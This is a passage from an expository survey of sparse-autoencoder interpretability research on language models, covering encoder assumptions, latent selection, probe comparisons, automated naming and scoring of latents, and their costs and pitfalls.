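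*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each encoder design also comes with an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only when it is among the k most active, and the region where it fires depends on angles. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. Language models don't seem to be so regular, since they can represent truth along a single direction but the days of the week as a circle in a plane.

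Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on data ranging from artificial examples to the activations of real models, and found that the SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into their design. A new design, SpaDE, recovers some of these concepts. A dictionary may therefore lack a concept because of the encoder's activation function, σ, even when the text, layer and dictionary size are well chosen.

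These choices are weaker than labels. A researcher who picks TopK hasn't named any concept, and she couldn't say in advance which directions her choice will favor. Labels themselves come back later, when she has tens of thousands of latents and wants the one for French. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a common recipe. They ran labelled examples through the SAE and, for each latent, computed

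|average activity on positive examples − average activity on negative examples|.

SAE training fixed the directions without labels, but the researchers then used labels to choose which ones counted as the concept, keeping the latents with the largest differences.

With so many latents to choose from, some will match the labels by luck. If five of ten texts are in French, and a latent fires on each text with probability one half regardless of language, the chance that it fires on exactly the five French texts is 1 in 1,024. A dictionary of 16,384 such latents would have about 16 that look like perfect French detectors. Real latents fire much less often and not independently, so the number is only an illustration, but the risk of chance matches is why a researcher has to test the latent she chose on examples she didn't use to choose it.

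### Choosing a latent by its score

Even if the latent passes that test, it may not do what its score suggests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared scores based on activity with the effects of changing the latent. They used four pairs of a language model and an SAE, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers.

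In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. The discovery method ranked one latent first and another twenty-third. Zeroing the top-ranked latent changed the activation four times as much as zeroing the other, but it barely changed the probability. Zeroing the lower-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403.

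Guo and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose two entries of an activation always have the same value on ordinary texts, and the output depends only on the second. Across those texts, the first entry predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. But if you change the first entry by hand and leave the second alone, the output stays the same. Because the two entries never differ on ordinary texts, no score computed from those texts can show which one the output depends on.

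The alternative is to use the network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero and looked at the cases in which the output moved. The gradient gave the right direction of change in 91% to 97% of them, depending on the model, and a linear probe in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that never fire there, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. The gradient worked well for small changes, but its predictions failed for most latents when the researchers pushed them to five times their highest observed activity.

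Sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. Guo and colleagues still consider such scores useful for finding candidates. Showing that a candidate affects the output requires an intervention, as it does for a probe's direction.

### Scoring a dictionary against a list

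Researchers use labels again when they evaluate a dictionary. Nobody has a true list of the features in ordinary text, so Karvonen and colleagues turned to board games, where such a list is easy to write. Their chess network has eight layers and activations of 512 entries. It learned from 16 million human games, written as lists of moves, and plays a legal move 99.8% of the time. The chess list contains 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as a white knight on f3. The Othello list contains 128.

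Karvonen and colleagues scored the SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they find the single latent that best detects each property and compute its F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Coverage is the average of these best scores. For board reconstruction, they first use 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some property. They then try to rebuild the board in 1,000 other games by combining those latents.

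| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The chess SAE's score falls from 0.48 to 0.11 when the network is untrained, so most of what the SAE finds depends on what the network learned. The probes score far higher, but Karvonen and colleagues trained each one on labels for the same property they then tested it on.

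Low coverage together with high reconstruction suggests that the SAE has divided the board differently. Suppose three latents each fire on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, perhaps in different kinds of opening, and never fire by mistake. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5, but together they detect every knight on f3. A dictionary of such latents would have a coverage of 0.5 and perfect reconstruction. The real SAEs fall short of perfect reconstruction on both games, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that they miss some of what the network represents.

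A dictionary scores lower on coverage if it divides the board differently from the list, even if the network divides the board the same way the dictionary does. Finding a real feature that isn't on the list doesn't raise an SAE's score either. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions. Any test that uses probes as the standard has the same problem, including tests for latents that fail to fire where they should.

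Without such lists, though, dictionaries are hard to compare. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents, and the two sizes scored about equally on the usual label-free measures. The larger one scored higher on the measures based on the list. The figures in the table are also the best from more than 500 SAEs for each game, so labels helped determine which results it shows.

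### Tests on concepts known in advance

A researcher who already knows which concept she wants to detect may just want the better detector, regardless of how the network divides up concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 latents, with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

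The study tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the five ordinary methods. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. Choosing on validation data guards against trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went down slightly.

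Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that, but they thought SAEs would help under harder conditions, when a ready-made set of meaningful latents could make up for poor data. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs had no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with changed test examples, such as sentences in another language, ordinary logistic regression usually did better than SAEs. The core results also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

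Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the ordinary methods did best there, which may favor those methods. A concept that needs one latent at another layer might need many at layer 20, and this would hurt a probe restricted to a few latents more than one that can use the whole activation. The choice of layer seems unlikely to explain a result so consistent over 113 tasks.

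To study one task in more depth, Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply. Other requests looked harmful but were innocent, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The test set included jailbreaks and ways of making innocent requests look harmful that were not in the training data.

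An ordinary linear probe for harmful requests was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of data and 0.999 on the new kind. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and worked on new examples of the familiar kinds, but they did worse on the unfamiliar kind. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would capture what makes a request harmful, while an ordinary probe, which isn't limited to a few latents, would rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

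The result has at least two possible explanations. The network may not represent harmful intent as a single unit, in which case the linear probe mixes many directions into a useful detector and the SAE correctly has no latent for it. Or the SAE may have lost information. Smith and colleagues tested for this by training linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Such a probe can combine all the latents, so its performance doesn't depend on how the SAE divides information among them. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, the switch reduced performance by only 0.0018 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Some relevant information was therefore missing from the reconstruction. The first explanation may also be true, but it can't account for all of the gap.

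### Tests on concepts nobody had named

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for their SAEs, in spotting a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. They removed this difference before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from a correction that the SAE had helped them make.

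Peng and colleagues collect larger successes of this kind. The main one is Movva and colleagues' method, which produced the earlier headline example. Movva and colleagues also used it to find differences between the two parties' speeches in the US Congress. The latents included one for criticism of inaction by Congress and one for tax cuts for the wealthy. They compared the method with several alternatives, including topic models, short word sequences, a language model asked directly for hypotheses, and the same procedure without an SAE. The SAE version produced more hypotheses that held up statistically, and human raters found them more helpful.

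This method needs labels for the outcome, which is how many readers each headline attracted, but nobody has to label headlines as being about protests. Choosing latents by how well they predict the outcome is less risky here than in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, because the claim is only that headlines about protests are associated with higher or lower readership. To show that the topic causes the difference, a researcher would need to run an experiment with headlines.

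A rough calculation supports Peng and colleagues' claim that unreliable latents do less damage here. Suppose a share p of headlines has some quality that raises readership by δ, and a latent fires on a share r of those headlines, chosen at random, and on no others. The difference in average readership between headlines that activate the latent and headlines that don't is

δ(1 − p)/(1 − pr).

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the estimated effect is about 0.95δ, only 5% too small even though the latent misses half of the relevant headlines. This calculation assumes the misses are random. If the latent fires only on headlines about violent protests, the researcher could form the wrong hypothesis.

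Other examples in the collection concern language models themselves. Tjuatja and Neubig used SAEs to find out how two models differ. One difference they found, which few people would have thought to test for, is that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 gives a higher probability than the 7-billion-parameter version to old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model from Anthropic wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". They used transcoders, a variant of SAEs that predicts a later layer's values instead of rebuilding its input. After the model wrote the first line and before it began the second, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. Changing these latents confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. For the sum 36 + 59, they found one latent for a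 last digit of 5 and another for adding roughly 40 and roughly 50, which together lead to 95.

### Does the distinction between known and unknown hold?

Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues' evaluation and AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, both start from named concepts, and simple methods outperform sparse autoencoders in both. The distinction also fits the low coverage on chess, but some results don't clearly fit either category.

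A few SAEs have done well with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study in which removing latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues regard such cases as niche, partly because the concept is so simple. In a study at Anthropic, SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting misuse related to biology when they used each latent's highest value across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar gain on some of their own tasks, but it mostly disappeared once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

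Ordinary probes can also help find faults in a dataset, even though SAEs should have a clear advantage when the fault is unknown. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find mislabelled sentences and accidental patterns in their data, but then got similar results by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest. Smith and colleagues suspect that this would also have worked for their question marks, though they aren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the SAE. The SAE may have saved time without finding anything that other methods couldn't.

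SAEs may be more useful for finding unknown concepts than for detecting known ones largely because the alternatives are weaker. Someone who has a concept and some labels can train a probe in minutes, and it will usually be good. For someone without a concept, the alternatives to SAEs are topic models, word counts and asking a language model, which are weaker methods. Peng and colleagues make a similar point when they explain the negative results. If this is the reason, a language model that is better at proposing hypotheses would reduce the advantage of SAEs, even if SAEs themselves stayed the same.

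There is also less evidence on the positive side. The comparison with other ways of generating hypotheses comes from the same five researchers who wrote the position paper, and it would be more convincing if others had repeated it. It does meet the critics' demand for discovery, since a language model asked to suggest concepts directly did worse. But it concerns headlines and speeches rather than models. Smith and colleagues remark that SAEs helped them investigate datasets as much as models in their own work.

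The rhyming couplet is better evidence about networks than any number of headlines. The SAE let Lindsey and colleagues find the "rabbit" latent without anyone listing "rabbit" before training, and they then changed the latent's activity and observed the effect on the second line. That intervention provided the evidence that the model uses the latent, and it would have been just as necessary if a probe had supplied the direction. Individual cases like this one don't show how often the same search finds nothing, or how often it finds a latent that fits the texts but has no effect.

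## How a latent is given a name

Lindsey and colleagues could recognize a plan to rhyme because they had names, such as "rabbit", for the active latents. After training, a latent has no name, only an index, a rule for when it fires, and a decoder direction. For latent 157 in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the rule consists of 3,584 encoder weights, a constant and a threshold, and the direction is a list of 3,584 numbers. The index is usually arbitrary, because the reconstruction x̂ is a sum and swapping latents 157 and 158 would not change it.

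A latent's name is a short text, called an explanation, that someone proposes after the latent is found. It can describe the inputs that make the latent fire, the latent's effect on the output, or both. Bricken and colleagues thought a useful dictionary should allow both descriptions, and that the two should be consistent. The usual procedure produces only a description of the inputs.

### From texts to an explanation

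Researchers can read the texts themselves when the dictionary is small. For dictionaries too large for that, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source procedure that uses language models to read the texts, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

Naming a latent starts with collecting texts. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent fired and how strongly. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in an average layer never fired, so there was nothing to base their names on. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%.

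The next step is to choose which excerpts to show. Paulo and colleagues used 40 per latent, each 32 tokens long. They could take the 40 with the highest activity, draw 40 at random from all those on which the latent fired, or divide those into ten groups by strength and take some from each. Names based only on the strongest excerpts tended to be short and specific. They were good at ruling out texts on which the latent did not fire, but often failed to cover texts on which it fired weakly. Sampling from all ten groups fixed this, but sometimes gave a name too broad to mean much.

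A language model called the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, then reads the excerpts. The prompt marks the tokens on which the latent fired, lists their activities after each excerpt, and asks for a concise description of what they have in common. For one latent, the excerpts included "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer answered "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these words often indicate a return or a reversal.

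A person can write the explanations instead of a model, but Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from Llama, the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored about the same. The length of the excerpts is a more serious limit, because 32 tokens are too few to show the pattern if a latent tracks something that happened several paragraphs earlier.

### How an explanation gets a score

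The explainer always returns an explanation, even if the excerpts have nothing in common, so researchers test each explanation on texts the explainer hasn't seen. If the explanation is right, a reader who knows only the explanation should be able to predict where the latent fires. This reader is usually a second language model, called the judge.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the oldest of these tests, simulation, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain single neurons of GPT-2, and others later applied the method to SAE latents. The judge reads the explanation and a text, and guesses how active the latent is on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guessed activities s and the true activities a,

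r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²),

where the sums run over all the tokens, and s̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the true activities, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a latent has activities of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0 on a text of five tokens. If the judge guesses 0, 0, 0, 5 and 0, the score is 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the judge puts the 5 one token too early, the score drops to −0.25, even though the judge was right that the text activates the latent. Simulation therefore tests whether an explanation picks out the exact token. Traditionally, researchers have run it only on texts that activate the latent, so it doesn't penalize an explanation that would also fit thousands of texts that don't.

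Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that include silent texts. In detection, the judge reads the explanation and a whole text, and answers yes or no: does the latent fire somewhere in it? Suppose the judge sees 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 on which it is silent. It accepts 45 of the firing texts and rejects 40 of the silent ones. The balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates,

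½ × (45/50 + 40/50) = ½ × (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85.

A judge that accepted everything would score ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. With equal numbers of firing and silent texts, balanced accuracy equals the share of correct answers, which is 85 out of 100 here. With 50 firing texts and 450 silent ones, a judge that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.5.

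In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used 50 firing and 50 silent texts in this way. They studied 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that each fire mainly on one human language, and the median detection score was 0.75. Across detection and the related fuzzing test, 85% of the judge's positive answers were correct, but it identified only 64% of the firing examples. The names may therefore have been too narrow more often than too broad, though a judge biased toward answering no would produce the same pattern.

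Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides for each text whether the marked tokens activate the latent. This makes it similar to simulation, because most tokens have an activity of exactly zero and the main difficulty is finding the few that don't.

Comparing fuzzing with detection can expose a faulty explanation. For example, a latent might fire on full stops only in legal documents, while its explanation is just "full stops". In fuzzing, the judge accepts texts with marked full stops and rejects most texts with other tokens marked, so the score is high. In detection, nearly every text on which the latent doesn't fire also contains a full stop, so the judge accepts almost everything and the score is close to 0.5.

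Some studies ask the judge for a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and report the AUC, the measure Kantamneni and colleagues used for probes. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) score detection and fuzzing this way in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They find that scores depend more on choices such as which test texts to use than on the SAE's design.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale by how well each fit texts they had read. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Another method, which takes much less compute, turns the explanation and the texts into embeddings and checks whether the explanation is closer to the firing texts than to the silent ones. Its correlation was only 0.32.

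### Names based on the output

Latent 157 shows what can go wrong when the excerpts are the only evidence. Its explanation had a detection score of just 0.6, and Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. But when they activated the latent, the model produced words related to reputation. The latent fires where such words are likely to come next. One word is enough to describe its effect on the output, but to describe the inputs, an explainer would have to restate much of what the model had computed by layer 32.

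A quick way to estimate that effect is vocabulary projection. At its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final activation by a vector u that belongs to the token. Vocabulary projection does the same with a decoder direction d,

score of a token = u · norm(d),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The highest scores go to the tokens that the latent promotes most directly. Leaving the rescaling aside, suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), u is (1, 2) for "war", and u is (2, −1) for "match". The scores are 2.2 and 0.4. If the latent fires with an activity of 1 and later layers don't interfere, the odds of "war" over "match" are multiplied by e^1.8, or about 6.

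Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to an explainer, which wrote a description from them. They also tried TokenChange, which sets the latent to a high activity on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. TokenChange takes longer, but it accounts for what the later layers do with the direction.

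They compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, based on the excerpts that activate the latent most strongly, in two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the latent if the description is right and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the latent is more active on the first five. In the output test, the model under study writes three sets of text, one while the researchers amplify the latent and one for each of two other latents they amplify instead. A judge then picks the set that best fits the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

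For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for TokenChange. The ordinary descriptions did better on the input test. Combining all the evidence usually gave the best result on both tests, which suggests that inputs and outputs hold different information about a latent.

The text that activates a latent can differ in subject from the text it promotes. One latent in the study fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so an explainer given only those excerpts would name it something like "competitive business". But the latent promotes the idea of war in the output. Together, these findings suggest that it helps to produce phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who amplified it to get text about business would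 therefore promote the idea of war instead. Using it to detect texts about war would also work poorly, because it would mostly find financial news.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of name by hand for 100 latents. The names were similar for 41. For 23, the output name was a more general version of the input name, and for another 23 the two described different aspects that fit together, as in the example of war. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so mismatches may be more common among latents in general.

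Names based on the output can also help with latents that seem never to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents, projected them onto the vocabulary and used the resulting tokens and descriptions to write prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from the feed-forward layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. Activating a latent this way shows that it can fire, but is little evidence that it does so in ordinary text.

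All these methods depend on the vocabulary. If a latent tracks a token's position in the text, no list of words will describe it well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't separate the concepts a latent promotes from those it suppresses, and they found the output test fairly noisy.

Steering gives more direct evidence, and Paulo and colleagues turned it into a score. A judge reads text that the model wrote with the latent amplified and text that it wrote without. The score is

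S = average of log p(name | amplified text) − average of log p(name | ordinary text),

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the words of the name after reading the text. A positive score means that the amplified text makes the name more likely. Researchers have to compare latents at the same strength of amplification, because a strong enough push makes any model repeat a few words, and the effect is then trivially easy to name. Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher scores on this test, as you would expect if some latents are easier to describe by their effects.

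### Names based on the weights

Vocabulary projection uses only the weights of the SAE and the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use weights as their main evidence. They ask four questions about each latent, one about its encoder weights and three about its decoder direction.

- **Which input tokens turn it on?** They multiply the encoder weights by each token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model.
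- **Which output tokens does it promote?** This is vocabulary projection.
- **Does it change what a position looks for?** In attention, each position in a text draws information from earlier ones by comparing its own query vector with their key vectors. Liu and Deng pass the decoder direction through the next layer's query weights.
- **Does it make a position more likely to be looked at?** They pass the direction through the next layer's key weights.

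Answering the first two questions can be enough to name a latent. For latent 0 at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the ten output tokens with the highest scores include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest". For latent 7099, all ten are forms of "your" or "yours", some in other languages.

Most latents don't give such a tidy list. Liu and Deng count a list as coherent if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, their embeddings are similar, and the scores are concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B have coherent lists of output tokens. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, so they don't show that the other three quarters of latents lack a meaning. Liu and Deng set the cut-offs so that half of the latents in one chosen layer pass each criterion. In that layer, between 0% and 50% of latents could pass all three, and 12.5% would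 if the criteria were independent.

The pattern across layers is more informative because it changes little when the cut-offs change. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the early layers have coherent input tokens, but few have coherent output tokens. In the last layers, over half have coherent output tokens and few have coherent input tokens. Naming latents only by their outputs would therefore reveal little about this model's early layers, where many latents seem to detect the current input word.

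Liu and Deng also set latents to zero to test whether the weights had predicted their effects. They paired latents that had a coherent list with comparable latents that did not, and measured how much the logit of the top token changed. The change was larger for the latent with the coherent list in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and the model.

Other latents strongly affect attention. Liu and Deng used latents' weights to identify those that focus a position's attention on a few targets. Removing these latents changed attention far more than removing comparable ones, with a median ratio of at least 43 in every test. A latent can have this effect without corresponding to any recognizable token. An explainer given only excerpts will still name it, but the name will describe where the latent fires and leave out what it does. For this reason, critics of SAEs expect some latents to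 have no good short name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues named the latent that promotes "war" from its inputs and outputs alone, but its weights could suggest yet another name. Suppose, for illustration, that its encoder weights best matched the embeddings of "trade", "bidding" and "culture". "Words that often come before 'war'" would then be a better description than "competitive business". Unlike "competitive business", it predicts that the latent fires on "culture" in an article about museums, so a researcher could choose between the two by testing a few sentences.

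Reading the weights also has limits. The projections apply the model's rescaling to a single direction, whereas the model rescales the whole activation. They trace only the most direct routes, so they may not show the effect of a latent that acts mainly through several later layers.

### Training a model to name directions

So far, each latent has needed its own set of excerpts or its own list of tokens. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to turn a decoder direction into words. Their main version starts from Gemma 3 27B and works with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. The model gets a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At layer 16, the researchers change the activations h at certain positions in the prompt to

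h′ = h + α · n̄ · d/‖d‖,

where d is the latent's decoder direction, n̄ is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α is 0.2. The direction is the only information that the model gets about the latent. The later layers process the changed activations, and the model writes a name.

An untrained model can hardly do this, so Meng and colleagues trained the later layers on up to 48,000 pairs of a latent and its explanation. They left the first 16 layers unchanged so that directions would keep their meaning. The explanations came from Neuronpedia, a public website of automatically written explanations for many SAEs. Before training, a language model removed explanations that were vague or didn't fit their excerpts.

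A judge compared the system's names with Neuronpedia's for 1,000 latents that the system hadn't trained on. The names agreed for 52.3% of latents, compared with 1.6% before training. Training on only 1,500 pairs gave 36.4% agreement. Agreement was 80.5% on 200 latents with low index numbers and especially clear explanations. Gemma Scope 2's training gives priority to reconstruction from the low-numbered latents, so the index isn't arbitrary.

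Results were worse with smaller models and at later layers. A version based on Gemma 3 1B agreed with Neuronpedia for fewer than 20% of latents at layer 7, and the 27B version agreed for 26.7% at layer 53. The result at layer 53 may be worse because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words, but each layer has its own SAE, so the latents at layer 53 could also be harder to name.

The system can name latents from dictionaries it wasn't trained on. Without more training, the main version agreed with Neuronpedia for 64.4% of latents from a smaller dictionary at the same layer. For latents from another model, Meng and colleagues fit a linear map between the two models' activations and use it to convert each latent's direction. With this map, the 27B version named latents from Gemma 3 1B about as well as a version trained on the smaller model. The system can also name a sum of directions.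 When the researchers added a direction it called "love and enthusiasm" to one it called "coffee and its contexts", it named the result "love of coffee".

The main weakness is that an explanation can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't establish correctness. Neuronpedia's explanations come from the excerpts with the highest activity. A system that learns from them can learn their mistakes, and repeating those mistakes would raise its score. The test latents had also passed a filter for clear explanations, so agreement would probably be lower on a random sample. The researchers ran each version once and mainly used one family of models.

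The system sometimes seems to do more than imitate its training data. Neuronpedia describes latent 14949 as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The system calls it "forever", which is more exact, because the latent is always most active on the token "forever" in the excerpts. Another latent, which Neuronpedia describes as energetic social activities, is always most active on "lively". The system calls it "lively atmosphere", and the extra word "atmosphere" makes the name less exact. The researchers chose such cases by hand, so the cases don't show how often the system improves on its training data.

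### What naming costs

Writing an explanation is much cheaper than scoring it, because the explainer reads 40 short excerpts once, while a judge reads 100 texts for each test. Andrylie and colleagues paid about $50 for their 540 latents, using GPT-4.1: $5 for the explanations and $45 for the detection and fuzzing scores. The largest dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4, has 16 million latents. At the same rate, naming all of them would cost

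16,000,000 × $50/540 ≈ $1.48 million.

Scores account for about $1.33 million of this and explanations for about $148,000. The total doesn't include the cost of running the model under study to collect the texts.

The cost depends heavily on the choice of judge. The table applies Paulo and colleagues' estimates, which assume 100 texts per latent, to 16 million latents.

| Scoring method | Llama 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
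|---|---|---|
| Detection | $94,000 | $880,000 |
| Fuzzing | $108,000 | $992,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $576,000 | $5.0 million |
| Simulation, token by token | $3.0 million | $35 million |

With Llama, detection and fuzzing together cost about $202,000, less than a sixth of the figure based on GPT-4.1. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama and Claude gave similar distributions of scores on these two tests, so the more expensive judge seems to add little.

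The paper's estimate for writing explanations with Llama is $200 per million latents, or $3,200 for 16 million. This looks too low. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens make 1,280 tokens per latent, and the paper's scoring estimates imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens. At that price, the excerpts alone would cost about $7,000 for 16 million latents, which is still small compared with the cost of scoring.

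More recent work has also used cheaper models. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash, from Google's lower-priced line, both to write explanations and to score them. The bill is proportional to the price per token, so a model at a tenth of GPT-4.1's price would reduce the $1.48 million to about $148,000. A researcher who only needs the average quality of a dictionary's names can score a random sample. At Andrylie and colleagues' rate, scoring 1,000 latents costs about $83, but it doesn't show which of the unscored names are wrong.

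Newer methods save more computation by not using the excerpts. In a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, vocabulary projection takes roughly 1.8 billion operations per latent. A processor performing 10¹⁴ operations per second could project 16 million latents in about five minutes, though a language model still has to turn each list of tokens into a phrase. Once trained, Meng and colleagues' system needs one short prompt per latent, but preparing the filtered explanations for that training takes a lot of computation. Neither method tests the names it produces, so to check a name, a researcher still has to use a judge or run an experiment on the model.

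## Whether the names can be trusted

A judge's score is often the only evidence that a latent's name is right. People rely on the name when they search a dictionary for "harmful requests" or amplify a latent called "love of coffee". A name can score well and still be wrong in a way that matters for that use.

### Four ways a name can fail

Suppose a latent fires only on texts about baseball. The name "sport" is too broad, because the latent doesn't fire on tennis, and "home runs" is too narrow, because it also fires on texts about pitchers. "Baseball" would be right, but if the latent also fired weakly on cricket scores and theatre tickets, the name would describe only its strongest activations. Even a name that fit every input could mislead someone who amplifies the latent, if doing so made the model write about statistics.

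The usual tests catch some of these errors much better than others, and they can miss a name that is too broad. Suppose 2% of the texts in a corpus are about sport, a fifth of those are about baseball, and a latent that fires only on the baseball texts is named "sport". In a detection test, a judge uses the name to predict which texts the latent fires on, so it correctly accepts every baseball text. If the texts on which the latent doesn't fire are sampled at random, only about 1.6% of them are about sport, so the judge makes few mistakes and its balanced accuracy is 0.99. If those texts were all about other sports, the judge would wrongly accept them all and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

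A name that is too narrow lowers the score more reliably, as long as the firing texts include weak activations. If the test uses only the texts with the strongest activations, and those all mention home runs, the name "home runs" gets a perfect score even if it is too narrow. Detection can't test whether a name describes the latent's effect on the model's output, because the judge isn't shown that output.

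There is some evidence for each kind of error, though nobody seems to have counted them all in one dictionary. Liu and Deng write that the usual explanations are often broad summaries, and cite a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues that found them superficial and oversimplified. Andrylie and colleagues' scores suggested that some names are too narrow, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test suggested that some miss what the latent does.

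### An early warning from BERT

The problem with relying on the strongest activations was known before SAEs were used on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran a large set of sentences through the model, chose a neuron in its last layer and read the sentences that activated it most strongly. These sentences seemed to share a meaning, but with a different set of sentences the same neuron seemed to mean something else.

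Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrowness of ordinary text collections, which each cover only a small part of what people can write in English. To see how the two can combine, suppose a neuron's value is 3 for sentences that are about animals or contain dates, and 0 for everything else. Its top sentences would all be about animals in a collection of pet owners' questions, and would all contain dates in a collection of history articles. Someone reading only one collection would see a clear pattern but have no way to discover the other.

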